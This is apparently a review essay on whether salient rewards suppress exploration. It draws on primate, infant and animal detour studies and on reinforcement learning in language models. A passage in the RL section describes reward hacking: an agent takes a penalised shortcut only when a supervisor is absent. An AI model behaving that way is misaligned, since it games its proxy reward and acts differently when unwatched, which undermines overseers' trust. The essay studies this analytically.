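# Does a Salient Reward Suppress Exploration? Evidence from Primates, Reinforcement Learning and Language Models

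## Reward salience, exploration and the detour problem

In a detour problem, an animal can see a goal, but a barrier blocks the direct path and leaves a roundabout one open. Psychologists have set such problems since the early twentieth century, and Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017), in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, counted at least 127 studies on at least 96 species. In a common version for primates, the experimenter puts a piece of fruit inside a small clear box with one open side and turns the opening to the left or right, so the monkey has to reach around to get the fruit. Young monkeys, and human infants in their first year, often reach straight for the food instead, hit the clear wall, and reach again. *Early Presymptomatic and Long-Term Changes of Rest Activity Cycles and Cognitive Behavior*, an experiment on a monkey model of Parkinson's disease, scored these errors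 as "barrier hits". Its monkeys had one minute to get the fruit, and in a third of the trials the opening faced them so that reaching around would not become automatic.

The straight reach is a prepotent response, the action that a situation triggers by default. Psychologists call the ability to hold back such a response inhibitory control. A monkey that keeps hitting the wall when the open side is a few centimetres away also shows lock-in, meaning that it continues with one strategy although a better one is available and untried. Programs that learn from reward can get stuck in a similar way, and so can language models. Whether an attractive reward causes all of these cases by suppressing exploration depends a good deal on what "attractive" means.

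### Three senses of reward salience

Reward salience is how strongly a reward, or a cue for it, attracts attention, prompts action or drives learning. Experimenters have manipulated quite different things to study it.

Some experiments change the goal's perceptual salience, which is high when the goal is visible or near, without changing the value of the food. Kabadayi and colleagues report that cats, chickens, dogs, mice and human infants tend to detour better around an opaque barrier than around an almost identical clear one, and that detours become easier as the goal moves farther away. Wolfgang Köhler watched a dog push against a wire fence with its target just on the other side, and blamed "the very nearness" of the target. Juszczak and Miller (2016), in *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers*, take this remark as the starting point for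 later tests.

Motivational salience is high when the reward is large or the animal badly wants it. Hunger and better fruit both raise it. Neuroscientists use a narrower term, incentive salience, for a temporary peak in wanting that a cue triggers. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, it makes the cue itself attractive and draws the animal towards it. Cues are often in plain view, so perceptual and motivational salience tend to rise together outside the laboratory. An experimenter can vary them separately by giving a hungry monkey an opaque box or a well-fed one a clear box.

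Learning salience applies to algorithms that learn from reward. Such an algorithm has a rule for changing its behaviour after each reward, and a reward has high learning salience when it accounts for nearly all of these changes. This can happen if the reward is frequent or large enough. The algorithm does not need to have the reward in view or to have anything that corresponds to hunger.

Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others without an argument. For example, infants do better with an opaque box, but this does not directly support the claim that large rewards narrow exploration during training, even though "salient rewards suppress exploration" would describe both.

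### A choice between two levers

A small example helps explain the algorithmic terms. Suppose an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions and receives rewards, has two levers. The left lever has given 3 points every time. The agent has never pressed the right lever and initially guesses that it gives 1 point, but it actually gives 5.

The value of an action is the reward the agent expects from it, including any later rewards it leads to. Here the agent's estimates are 3 for left and 1 for right. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing, usually a probability for each action. The agent exploits when it takes the action with the highest estimated value. It explores when it tries an action whose result is uncertain, giving up some immediate reward.

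An agent that only exploits will keep pressing the left lever forever, because each press confirms its estimate of 3 for that lever and it never tries the other one, so it can't correct its estimate of 1. *Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, explains that an agent gets good estimates only for actions it has tried many times, so one that always exploits may never find an action better than its current favourite. This can happen even when the left lever's reward isn't salient, since a wrong estimate and a modest lead are enough.

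The usual remedy is to have the agent sometimes choose the action that looks worse, but less often the worse it looks. A parameter called the temperature sets how evenly the agent spreads its choices across actions with different estimated values. With a gap of 2 points between the estimates, an agent at a temperature of 1 presses right about once for every seven presses of left, and soon discovers the 5. The ratio is about one to three at a temperature of 2 and one to 55 at 0.5, and the chance of pressing right approaches zero as the temperature does. Lock-in therefore lasts longer when the temperature is lower or the gap is wider, and a strong reward on the left widens the gap.

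Exploration can also reduce reward. If the right lever really did give 1 point, each press of it would forgo 2 points. Some reluctance to explore is therefore sensible, and an agent that tries few alternatives is not necessarily making a mistake.

### Training on outcomes, and two kinds of reward

Developers apply the same ideas to language models, where the policy is the probabilities the model assigns to what it might write or do next. Outcome-reward reinforcement learning (RL) scores only the final result of an attempt, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or a program passes its tests. The score does not identify which steps were useful.

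A widely used method of this kind is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* as an alternative to training a second model to estimate values, because it needs fewer computing resources. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm compares the reward of each with the group's mean. If one attempt in four succeeds and earns 1 point, the mean is 0.25, so the success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful one. If all four fail or all four succeed, every score is zero. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) stress in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* that the model learns nothing from such a group. The standard version of GRPO, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, also divides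 the scores by the spread of the group's rewards. This changes the size of the scores, but the model still learns nothing when every attempt fails.

An agent's training score may not measure what the designers want. A proxy reward is the score an agent trains on or sees. A hidden reward is a second score, which the agent never sees, that experimenters can compute in a test environment to measure what they want. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, recorded both in text versions of some small grid games (they call the proxy the "observed" reward). In one game, a shortcut crosses a tile where the agent is penalised only while a supervisor is present, but the designers want it to keep off the tile in either case. An agent that takes the shortcut whenever the supervisor is away collects a high proxy reward and a low hidden one. Gaining a high proxy reward without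 doing what the designers intended is called reward hacking.

The example shows that "lock-in" is ambiguous, because "a better strategy" can mean one that earns more of the hidden reward or more of the proxy reward. The agent on the shortcut could earn more hidden reward, but with the supervisor away the shortcut earns the most proxy reward, so an agent that explored the whole grid would still come back to it. More exploration can be expected to help by itself only where the better strategy also earns more of the reward the agent trains on.

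### The reward's pull, or something missing

One explanation of lock-in is that the reward itself suppresses the search for alternatives. Animal researchers call this a "knowing/acting mismatch", an idea that owes much to Adele Diamond's work with infants. On this account, the animal knows how to reach around the barrier, as its success with an opaque box shows, but seeing the food makes it reach straight ahead anyway. Çağatan and Zhao similarly argue that the models they trained were competent enough to go for the nearest reward from the start, and so settled on a locally rewarding strategy before they found the safe one.

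The rival explanation is that the learner lacks relevant experience. Few animals encounter glass in the wild, and an animal that has never touched a transparent wall has no reason to think it is solid. A study of pheasants, *Do detour tasks provide accurate assays of inhibitory control?* (van Horik, Langley and colleagues, 2018), gives this some support. Birds that had practised on one transparent obstacle pecked less at the next, although it had a different shape. A model in training may lack successful attempts. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small models on puzzle games and found that RL taught them a rare but correct action only when enough groups of attempts included a win that used it.

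In animals, the two explanations are fairly easy to tell apart because each implies a different remedy. If the sight of the food makes the animal reach straight for it, covering the front of the box should help. If the animal doesn't understand glass, practice with glass should help, even with the food in full view.

In a learning algorithm, high learning salience can cause a shortage of successes. Each reward for the familiar action makes that action more likely, which leaves fewer chances for the other action to occur and succeed. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues observed this effect in cases where the correct action was rare at the outset and training made it rarer. To tell which factor is responsible, a researcher has to change one while holding the other steady, for instance by supplying more successes without changing the reward for the familiar action.

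Lock-in could be good or bad for safety. Çağatan and Zhao treat it as a hazard because their models settled on strategies that scored well on the proxy but badly on the hidden reward. But if training can only reinforce what succeeds during training, a model won't learn a harmful trick it never tries, so the narrow exploration that keeps it from finding the safe route may also keep it from finding a worse exploit. Proof that salient rewards suppress exploration therefore would not settle whether designers should make rewards less salient. Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* that the field has paid too little attention to what models explore during RL.

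### What would count as evidence of suppression

A monkey may hit the clear wall for several reasons, so a failure alone does not show that the reward suppressed exploration. The monkey may be unable to resist the fruit, may never have seen clear plastic before, or may be repeating the reach that worked on the last trial. It may also be persistent in general. Among pheasants, the birds that pecked longest at unreachable mealworms under a dish also pecked most at the clear barriers.

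To show that a salient reward suppresses exploration, an experiment must vary a defined form of salience, keep the available solution the same, and count the alternatives the agent tries. The usual control in detour research meets the first two requirements. The animal learns the way around an opaque box and then faces a transparent one with the same opening.

*Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) demonstrate inhibitory control in a detour task* (Hope, Jacobson and colleagues, 2026) shows why the control matters. Its 16 elephants first learned to reach a trunk around an opaque box, then met a clear one with holes in the front that let out the smell of the food. They took an average of 1.51 seconds from first touching the box to entering the opening with the opaque box and 1.16 seconds with the clear one, which is not a reliable difference. When the experimenters later turned the clear box's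 opening to a new side, the average rose from 2.21 seconds to 8.18. The food was equally visible before and after the turn, so the sight of it cannot explain the delay, but a habit of reaching the old way can. Someone who had watched only the slow trials might well have blamed the sight of the food. The result does not rule out an effect of perceptual salience in general, because elephants rely less on vision than on smell, hearing and touch, and Hope and colleagues allow that the clear box may not have tempted them much.

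Time to success is only a rough proxy for the number of alternatives tried, which researchers can count directly with language models. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), by Austin, Suleman and Cheung, a model repeatedly chooses among three options whose average payoffs stay fixed while the labels change. In one condition the labels are random strings, and in another they are "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". The experimenters record how many distinct options the model has tried, from one to three. A label that indicates a high reward raises motivational salience without changing which option is best, so a lower count under that label is evidence of suppression. It does not by itself show that the model made a mistake, because a model that follows a truthful label does not need to try the other options. Austin and colleagues therefore also swapped the labels, putting "Highest" on the option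 that paid least.

Experimenters who vary the size of a reward need to take more care to keep the solution fixed. In the clear box, a bigger piece of fruit doesn't change the solution, because the animal can still reach it only through the side opening. With the two levers, however, raising the left lever's reward from 3 points to 10 makes it the better lever, so an agent that never tries the right one loses nothing. Researchers who strengthen one reward and then find less exploration still have to show that the neglected option was worth finding.

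## The view that a visible reward captures action: detour reaching in monkeys and infants

In *The Mentality of Apes*, Köhler describes first throwing food some distance beyond a wire fence, and his dog ran out to it at once in a wide curve. When he repeated the test, he dropped the food just outside the fence, directly in front of her, and she stayed there nosing the wire. She had already gone round the same fence by the same route, so ignorance of either can't easily explain her failure.

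On the capture view, the perceptual salience of the food was enough to keep the dog from a detour she was able to make. Köhler attributed her concentration on the food to her sense of smell, so he did not think vision was the only sense involved.

Another of his tests fits the same view, because the dog managed a longer detour when the food was out of sight. He tempted her to an open window, threw food out and shut the window. Through the glass she could see only the tops of distant trees. She jumped at the pane once, stood for a moment, then ran out of the door and round the house to the food.

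Hens did much worse. They kept rushing at a wire fence with food behind it even when they knew the fence and most of the way round. Some ran back and forth until they happened to reach a spot where the way round was shorter, then suddenly ran the rest without stopping. Chimpanzees went round almost any obstacle if they could see enough of the possible routes. Köhler gave no counts for any of this, and the comparison of near and far food used only one dog.

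### Object retrieval in the first year

Adele Diamond turned the clear-box problem into a scored task for infants, with a toy in place of the fruit. In *Insights from a Career at the Border of Developmental Psychology*, Diamond (2025) recounts adapting the task from an experiment on monkeys with brain damage and naming it "object retrieval". The experimenter varies which side of the box is open, how deep the toy lies and where the box stands, and the infant can keep trying. Diamond tested infants every two weeks from 6 to 12 months of age.

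By about 7 months, infants could get the toy out through an open top. When the opening was at the side, they succeeded only if they were looking at the toy through the opening as they reached. Infants of 7.5 to 8 months failed when the toy was deep inside a side-opening box, where an infant sitting normally sees it through a closed wall.

Many infants of this age found a partial solution. They lifted the front of the box with both hands so they could see the toy through the opening and reach straight for it. But when they lowered one hand to reach in, the other hand tended to drop too. The box came down, the toy was back behind a closed wall, and the infants stopped reaching. They would then lift the box and try again.

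At eight and a half to nine months, infants leaned far over to look through the side opening and reached in with the arm on the other side of the body. Diamond called this the "awkward reach" and considers it a clever solution, because the infant can keep looking through the opening and watch the whole movement of the arm. Infants who leaned over, saw the toy through the opening and then sat up again before reaching usually failed, though they very likely knew where the opening was, having just looked through it.

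Around the same age, some infants could lift the box, look in, then complete the reach while looking through the closed top. By 11 months they could hold the box up with one hand and reach in with the other. At 12 months, infants often reached into the opening without first looking through it on that trial.

Infant rhesus monkeys go through similar stages faster than human infants. Diamond (1991), in *Guidelines for the Study of Brain-Behavior Relationships During Development*, summarises work with the neuroscientist Patricia Goldman-Rakic in which monkeys aged one and a half to two and a half months made the awkward reach and almost never reached into the opening unless they had first looked into it. By four months they often reached in without looking. The similarity suggests that infants' errors don't depend on anything peculiar to human upbringing. But it doesn't show whether infants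 improve because they get better at inhibiting the direct reach or because they learn about objects, since young monkeys and human infants both gain experience as their brains mature.

Diamond has more direct evidence that infants can understand more than their movements show. Bower, a developmental psychologist, had found that infants would retrieve an object several inches behind a clear screen but not one directly behind it. He concluded that they didn't understand that two touching objects are still separate. Diamond saw the same pattern in 7-month-olds, who could get a Lego brick from the centre of an open-topped box but not from against its front wall.

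Diamond and Gilbert then varied separately whether the brick touched the wall and whether the infant could reach it in a straight line. Only the path of the reach mattered. When the hand had to go over the front wall and then change direction, it often grazed the top edge. When it did, 7-month-olds grasped the edge by reflex about 75% of the time and pulled the hand back about 20% of the time. The 10-month-olds grasped it 25% of the time and almost never pulled back.

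This supports the idea that infants know more than their reaching reveals, but it weakens one piece of evidence for capture by a nearby reward. Kabadayi and colleagues cite Diamond and Gilbert's work among their evidence that a nearer goal is harder to detour to. But Diamond attributes the difficulty of getting the brick against the wall to the shape of the reach and a reflex that the edge set off, which doesn't require the nearer brick to be more tempting.

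### Near food and far food

In *Defying Food*, Junghans, Sterck and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of distance in two experiments on long-tailed macaques. They started from the idea of an affordance, a possibility for action that an object offers. Seeing a mug with its handle to the right, for example, prepares the right hand to grasp it. Earlier research had found this preparation only for objects close enough to act on, so Junghans and colleagues expected monkeys to have more trouble holding back a reach for near food than for far food.

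A clear Plexiglas screen separated the monkey from a table. The screen had two holes, one towards each side, which were 5.8 cm wide and 53.8 cm apart. Every session began with six training trials, in which the experimenter guided the monkey to one of the holes and put a raisin right behind it. Once the monkey had reached through a hole six times, the test trial began. The monkey sat midway between the holes, and the experimenter put a raisin either 10 cm or 25 cm behind the screen.

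The researchers counted a reach as direct if the monkey started to reach forward within two seconds of seeing the raisin and within 45 degrees of the straight line to it, even if the monkey stopped before touching the screen. The first experiment had sixteen monkeys, with six sessions planned for each. They reached directly on 79% of the near trials and 14% of the far trials.

All the raisins in training had been near, so the monkeys might simply have had more practice at reaching for near food. In a second experiment, with seven new monkeys, half the training raisins were near and half far. The proportions were now 0.95 for near food and 0.48 for far food.

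The differences are large, but the samples are small. It is also not entirely clear how many animals each analysis included. Paired comparisons of 16 and 7 monkeys should have 15 and 6 degrees of freedom, but the paper reports 14 and 7.

The near trials are good evidence for capture. The monkeys usually started with a reach that the screen blocked, even though they had just used the holes six times, so a lack of any experience with the screen can't be the reason. Habit is harder to rule out. During training the monkeys had sat in front of a hole and reached more or less straight ahead for the raisin, and they may have kept doing so when they sat in the middle.

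The far trials are harder to interpret. Junghans and colleagues chose a distance at which the food was difficult or impossible to reach, so a monkey that made no direct reach may have judged the raisin to be out of range rather than looked for another way to get it. The score also counted only direct reaches, so a monkey that sat still got the same score as one that put its arm through a hole. The experiments show that near food provokes the blocked reach, but not that moving the food away makes monkeys more likely to try the detour. Comparing two distances that were both within reach through the holes would test this better.

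Practice may have mattered too. Direct reaches for far food were much more common in the second experiment, where the monkeys had encountered far food during training. The two experiments used different animals, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Clear barriers and opaque ones

Replacing a clear barrier with an opaque one hides the goal without moving it. In *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers*, Juszczak and Miller did this with mice in a tank of shallow water. The mice first learned to swim straight to the goal, a platform where they could climb out. The experimenters then put a V-shaped barrier against the platform. It was clear for 11 mice, clear with white vertical stripes for another 11, and opaque white for 12. Each mouse had seven trials on the first day and five on the second.

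On each of the first six trials, the mice with the clear barrier spent reliably more time right in front of it than the mice with the opaque one. They also swam towards the platform at first, while the mice with the opaque barrier initially swam left or right. The capture view predicts both results.

The time the mice took to reach the platform fits less well. The three groups didn't differ reliably on the first trial, and the paper reports no reliable difference between the clear and opaque groups on later trials. Neither of these two groups was reliably faster than on its first trial until the fourth trial of the second day. The mice with the striped barrier were faster by the sixth trial of the first day, although they could also see the platform.

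Seeing the goal therefore seems to have kept the mice at the clear barrier, but it may also have helped them find the platform. The striped barrier let them see both the platform and the obstacle, which could explain why they learned fastest with it. If the sight of the goal were the only difficulty, the opaque barrier should have been the easiest.

About two weeks later, Juszczak and Miller briefly retrained the mice on their original barriers and then tested them all with the clear one. Mice that had learned with the opaque barrier now set off more directly towards the visible platform, but they got round the barrier without difficulty on the first trial, and their times did not differ reliably from those of the other groups. Seeing the platform still affected where they swam, but once they had learned to detour, it no longer kept them from getting round the barrier.

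The usual comparison replaces an opaque wall with a clear one, which makes the goal easier to see but also makes the wall harder to see. The striped barrier helps to reveal this flaw. *Inhibitory control in teleost fish*, a 2024 review, notes that researchers use a grid or fence when they want a fish to see the barrier and recognise that it needs to go round, and transparent material when they want to measure inhibition. A fish that fails with the transparent barrier may be drawn to the goal, or it may not have noticed the obstacle.

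Evidence from chickens avoids part of this problem. According to Kabadayi and colleagues, chickens detour better around a fence with horizontal bars than around one with vertical bars, probably because vertical bars give a moving bird a better view of the goal. Both fences are visible. Köhler's wire fence was visible too, so an inability to see glass can't explain his dog's failure.

Pheasants also performed differently on clear and opaque versions of two detour tasks. Van Horik and colleagues found that the birds took equally long to pick up a freely available mealworm near either version, so fear of an unfamiliar object is unlikely to explain the difference.

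Animals do not always do better with opaque barriers. The elephants in the first section showed no reliable difference between a clear box and an opaque one, and Kabadayi and colleagues cite work by Osthaus and colleagues as another exception. Individuals of the same species also vary. Some of Köhler's hens ran round the fence as soon as he shortened the detour, while others kept running at it. Later researchers found that chicks a few days old could detour remarkably well.

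### What brain damage does to the detour

Lesion experiments can test explanations for the failure. Moll and Kuypers (1977), in *Premotor Cortical Ablations in Monkeys*, removed areas towards the front of the brain that help control movement. The monkeys then had trouble reaching around a transparent obstacle to food with the arm on the opposite side of the body from the damage. This looks more like a problem of control than of understanding, because a monkey that didn't understand the obstacle should have had trouble with both arms.

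Those lesions were very large. Diamond and Goldman-Rakic later restricted the damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region on the upper outer surface of the frontal lobe, and found that this was enough to disrupt object retrieval. Diamond reports that adult monkeys with these lesions made the same awkward reach as 9-month-old infants and almost never reached into the opening without first looking through it. Monkeys with damage to the parietal cortex, which processes spatial information and helps plan movements, sometimes misjudged the edge of the opening at first but made none of the errors typical of infants.

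The animals may also have failed because of poor memory. *Successful Performance by Monkeys With Lesions of the Hippocampal Formation* (Diamond, Zola-Morgan and Squire, 1989) tested this with three monkeys that had damage to the hippocampus, a structure essential for remembering facts and events, and two monkeys with no damage. Each daily session had 21 trials, 18 of them with the opening on the left or right. A monkey passed when it got the food within three seconds on every trial in a session.

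All five monkeys passed on the second or third day, while monkeys with prefrontal lesions had needed four or five days in a similar test. The monkeys with hippocampal damage also never made the awkward reach, although they had poor memories. In a separate test, they correctly identified which of two objects was new 63% of the time after a ten-minute delay, compared with 86% for comparison monkeys.

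The contrast between monkeys with prefrontal damage and those with hippocampal damage rests on very few animals and a comparison between studies. The first group were rhesus macaques and the second were long-tailed macaques, and the two groups were tested at different intervals after surgery. Diamond and colleagues argue that the species difference is unlikely to explain the result, because undamaged long-tailed macaques did slightly worse than undamaged rhesus macaques.

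The result rules out only one kind of memory problem. A monkey at the box has to remember for a few seconds which sides it has tried and found closed. Prefrontal damage could impair this working memory even when the hippocampus is intact. According to Diamond's 2025 review, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is usually needed only when a task requires both working memory and inhibitory control. The lesion results therefore can't show that the whole deficit is a failure to resist the food.

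The same region is involved in a second task, in which no reward is in sight. In this "A-not-B" task, the experimenter hides food in one of two wells until the monkey has found it there twice in a row, then hides it in the other. After delays of two to five seconds, monkeys with prefrontal lesions chose correctly on 83% of trials when the food stayed in the well where they had just found it, but on only 49% when it moved. Monkeys with hippocampal damage chose correctly more than 90% of the time even when it moved. Covers hide the food when the monkey chooses, and the prepotent response is to reach for the well where it recently found food. Prefrontal damage thus seems to weaken control over prepotent responses more generally, including the direct reach for visible food.

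Chemical evidence points to the same brain system. Diamond (2001), in *Prefrontal Cortex Development and Development*, notes that MPTP, a toxin that lowers dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, also impairs object retrieval. The toxin also lowers dopamine in the striatum, a deeper structure, but lesions there do not impair object retrieval.

The link to normal development is less direct. Fox and Bell found that electrical activity over the frontal lobes increased in each infant around the time that infant improved on object retrieval and A-not-B. This is a correlation, and when Diamond reviewed the field in 1991, no one had tested object retrieval in infant monkeys with prefrontal lesions.

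### Knowing the way and taking it

Researchers infer a gap between knowing and acting when animals can get around an opaque barrier but not a clear one. Infants sometimes show a similar gap in the A-not-B task. Diamond describes infants who looked at the new, correct hiding place while reaching for the old one. Infants also make this error, though less often, when the covers are transparent and they can see the toy in its new place. In that case, they reach to the old place out of habit despite seeing the toy elsewhere, so a visible reward does not always capture action, even in infants who are poor at inhibiting a response.

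Work with older children suggests why a prepotent response might displace the correct one. In the day–night task, a child has to say "day" to a picture of the moon and "night" to a picture of the sun. Four-year-olds were right 56% of the time, but 89% of the time when the experimenter chanted a short rhyme before they could answer. The delay helped even when a guessing game kept the children busy, so they were not using the time to work out the answer. Diamond, who had expected the opposite, concluded that the wrong response comes to mind quickly and then fades, which allows the child to give the right one.

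Delays have also helped preschoolers with a box-opening task. If the direct reach for visible food works the same way, a monkey held back for a few seconds should hit the wall less often, even though the delay teaches it nothing about the box. This prediction is uncertain because food that stays in view might keep renewing the urge to reach.

The argument from opaque barriers that animals know what to do but fail to do it assumes that they know a clear wall is solid. Researchers who attribute detour failures to inexperience dispute this assumption. It is safest for animals that have just used the way round, such as Köhler's dog and Junghans and colleagues' macaques.

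In those cases, however, an animal that knows about the open side and still reaches for the wall is failing to use an action whose result it can already predict. An agent would fail in the same way if it had correctly learned that the right lever gives 5 points but its hand kept going to the left one. Neither is a failure of exploration in the strict sense, because further exploration wouldn't teach the animal or the agent anything it needs.

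Capture can suppress exploration when the animal has not yet found the way round. The mice at the clear barrier spent their early trials close to the platform they could see, which left less time to search elsewhere. Köhler's hens sometimes found the detour by chance, when running back and forth took them towards the end of the fence. A hen that stayed against the wire opposite the food would have been less likely to find the way round.

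## When a larger or more wanted reward makes the problem harder

Junghans and colleagues offered their macaques a raisin at both distances, so the amount of food stayed the same. Testing whether wanting a reward more also makes it harder to get requires varying the amount, the kind of food or the animal's hunger. Much of the evidence on amount comes from a task with no barrier, in which an ape has to point at the food it wants less.

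### Pointing at less to get more

Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson originally planned the experiment now known as the reverse-reward task as a study of deception between chimpanzees, and published the first results in 1995. *Primate Numerical Competence*, by Boysen and Hallberg, describes the set-up. The experimenter showed one chimpanzee, the selector, two dishes with different amounts of candy. When the selector pointed at a dish, the experimenter gave the candy in it to a second chimpanzee and the candy in the other dish to the selector, so the selector had to point at the smaller amount to get the larger one.

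The first selector pointed at the larger amount on nearly every trial. The researchers changed the amounts from one and two pieces to one and four, then one and six, to make pointing at the smaller amount more worthwhile, but the chimpanzee kept pointing at the larger one. Her partner had by then sat through 24 sessions and collected most of the candy, but did no better when the two swapped roles.

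Boysen's group then tested five chimpanzees, including the first two, without a partner. Over 20 sessions, each chose the smaller amount on only 26% to 31% of trials. Competition with another animal therefore couldn't explain the errors. Confusion about which dish held more couldn't explain them either, because a chimpanzee that couldn't tell would have chosen the smaller amount about half the time.

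These chimpanzees had already learned what Arabic numerals stand for, so the researchers could replace the candy with numerals. A chimpanzee that pointed at "1" when the other card showed "4" received four candies. Two animals alternated between this version and the original over eight sessions. With numerals, they reliably chose the smaller number from the first trial. Whenever the candy came back, they again chose the smaller amount less than half the time. *Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Boysen, Berntson and colleagues, 1996) found the same immediate change in all five chimpanzees.

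A chimpanzee that had not learned the reversed rule would have had no reason to prefer the smaller numeral on the first trial with numerals. The animals had apparently learned the rule from the candy trials, although they broke it on most of those trials. This is better evidence of a gap between knowing a rule and acting on it than success with an opaque box, because there was no transparent wall for the chimpanzees to misunderstand.

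### Wanting the candy or choosing the bigger pile

It is less clear that the chimpanzees failed because they wanted the candy so much. In another experiment, they chose between two piles of limestone gravel, with stones larger than the candies, and received candy according to the same reversed rule. If the sight of food caused the failures, the chimpanzees should have done about as well with gravel as with numerals. Two of the five improved to about midway between their candy and numeral scores, but the group as a whole did not improve reliably. Boysen and Hallberg conclude that the chimpanzees had a bias towards the larger pile whether or not they could eat it. With only five animals, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of edibility.

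Boysen, Berntson and Mukobi (2001), in *Size matters*, varied the number and size of the candies. The chimpanzees generally pointed at the array with the greater total mass, and the size of the pieces influenced them more than the number. These results fit both a bias towards whatever looks bigger and a desire for more candy.

Seeing candy wasn't enough to cause the error. Boysen, Mukobi and Berntson (1999), in *Overcoming Response Bias Using Symbolic Representations of Number by Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, gave chimpanzees a choice between a numeral and a dish of candy. The chimpanzees chose correctly more often than chance and about as often as with two numerals. They scored below chance only when both options were candy. The researchers had predicted this pattern. They reasoned that interpreting a numeral makes the animal judge amounts more abstractly and weakens the pull of the candy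 next to it.

An animal may also fail because it misunderstands the task, even if its inhibitory control is good. In an earlier experiment, described in *Counting as the Chimpanzee Views It* (Boysen, 1992), chimpanzees saw a numeral on a screen and two arrays of candy, one of which matched the numeral. They ignored the numeral and pointed at the larger array, but learned the task once the experimenters replaced the candy with cards that had markers on them. Boysen thought the chimpanzees had taken the original version as a choice between two helpings of gumdrops.

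Monkeys have also been tested with two foods that differ in kind rather than amount. *Retesting reverse-reward performance in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus apella) after 16 years* (Sugimoto, Anderson and Kuroshima, 2026) describes the original experiment, which involved seven capuchins. Three began with a choice between a commercial food pellet and a similar-sized piece of apple, and all three scored above chance within ten sessions. The other four began with a choice between one piece of sweet potato and four, and none did. When the groups switched tasks, no monkey scored above chance.

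In the retest, two monkeys that had chosen correctly on 63% of the apple-and-pellet trials, by then in their late twenties, did so on only about 22%. A third monkey, aged 23, succeeded with apple and pellet for the first time, choosing correctly on 66.5% of trials. No capuchin in either study passed the version with different amounts of food. *Brown Lemurs Can Master the Qualitative Version of the Reverse-Reward Contingency* (Glady, Genty and Roeder, 2012) likewise found that lemurs could learn to choose the less attractive kind of food.

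Some capuchins managed the choice between apple and pellet, even though nearly all of them wanted the apple more. If desire were the whole problem, this choice should have been hard from the start, so their success suggests that a larger amount is particularly compelling in itself. However, their preference for apple over pellet may have been weaker than their preference for four pieces of sweet potato over one.

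### Hidden food and empty dishes

Vlamings, Uher and Call (2006), in *How the Great Apes Perform on the Reversed Contingency Task*, varied the amount of food and its visibility separately, so the effects of motivational and perceptual salience can be compared. They tested 18 apes (chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans). The apes first learned that three colours of lid stood for zero, one and four pieces of food. In 30 sessions of the reverse-reward task, they then chose between one piece and four or between none and four, with the dishes either open or covered by the coloured lids. These four kinds of trial came in random order.

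In the first session, the apes were below chance on all four kinds of trial. By the last session, they were above chance with one against four but not with none against four. They did better overall when lids hid the food, but only after the first ten sessions. Vlamings and colleagues suggest that the colour training delayed this benefit, because the apes had spent many sessions learning to pick the colour that stood for four.

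The amounts affected performance more than visibility did. Trials with zero and four pieces were harder than trials with one and four, even when lids covered both dishes, so the apes seem to have responded to the amounts they remembered as well as to what they could see. But zero may be a special case, because an ape had to point at an empty dish, or at a colour that meant "nothing", to get four pieces.

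According to Vlamings and colleagues, Boysen's group had also found that chimpanzees did worse as the difference between the two amounts grew. This could be because nearly equal amounts are hard to tell apart. An ape that can't tell them apart will score close to 50%, which looks like an improvement in an animal that usually chooses wrong. This explanation is simpler than saying a larger reward makes the problem harder, although a bigger difference also gives the animal more to gain by choosing correctly.

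Uher and Call later found the pattern this explanation predicts. When the two amounts were very different, apes new to the task scored well below 50% and experienced apes scored well above it. When the amounts were more similar, both groups scored closer to 50%.

Individuals differed far more than species. In the last ten sessions, six of the 18 apes (two chimpanzees, two bonobos and two orangutans) scored above chance on all four kinds of trial. Sandra, a ten-year-old chimpanzee, chose correctly on every open trial with one against four. Jahaga, another ten-year-old chimpanzee raised by her mother, was right on a quarter of them, and on only 2.5% of trials with none against four. Many of the apes were strongly drawn to the larger amount at first, but a third of the apes overcame this without any change to the rules.

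### What the wrong choice paid

In the original task, an animal that chooses four pieces still gets one, and this small reward might keep it choosing the larger amount. Silberberg and Fujita tested this idea in 1996 with three Japanese macaques, which had chosen correctly only about 50% of the time with one raisin against four. When the experimenters changed the task so that choosing four raisins brought nothing, the monkeys soon learned to choose one. Silberberg and Fujita thought the larger penalty for an error had helped the monkeys control themselves.

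A comparison with the apes' version shows that cost can't be the whole explanation.

| Version | If the animal chooses the larger amount | If it chooses the smaller amount |
|---|---|---|
| Original, one piece against four | Gets one | Gets four |
| Macaques' changed version, one against four | Gets nothing | Gets four |
| Apes' version, none against four | Gets nothing | Gets four |

The last two versions give the same rewards. Yet changing the rewards seemed to help the macaques, while the apes did worse when choosing between none and four than between one and four. An unrewarded error may well help an animal learn, but having to reach towards nothing seems to hinder it more than the error helps.

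Murray, Kralik and Wise (2005), in *Learning to inhibit prepotent responses*, found that monkeys could learn the original version of the task with enough practice. Six rhesus macaques chose between one half-peanut and four, held in the experimenter's open hands. In the first session, they chose the smaller amount 11% of the time. All six learned to choose it on 90% of 100 trials, which took them an average of 1,087 trials. The fastest took about 340 and the slowest more than 2,700. They still did well when a second experimenter retested them, so they were probably not just reading signals from the first.

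Silberberg and Fujita had given their macaques only 200 trials of the original task, and researchers working with squirrel monkeys and lemurs also stopped after 200. Some of the species that failed might have succeeded with more trials. The extra practice also makes the result with the changed payoff harder to interpret, because the macaques took that version second.

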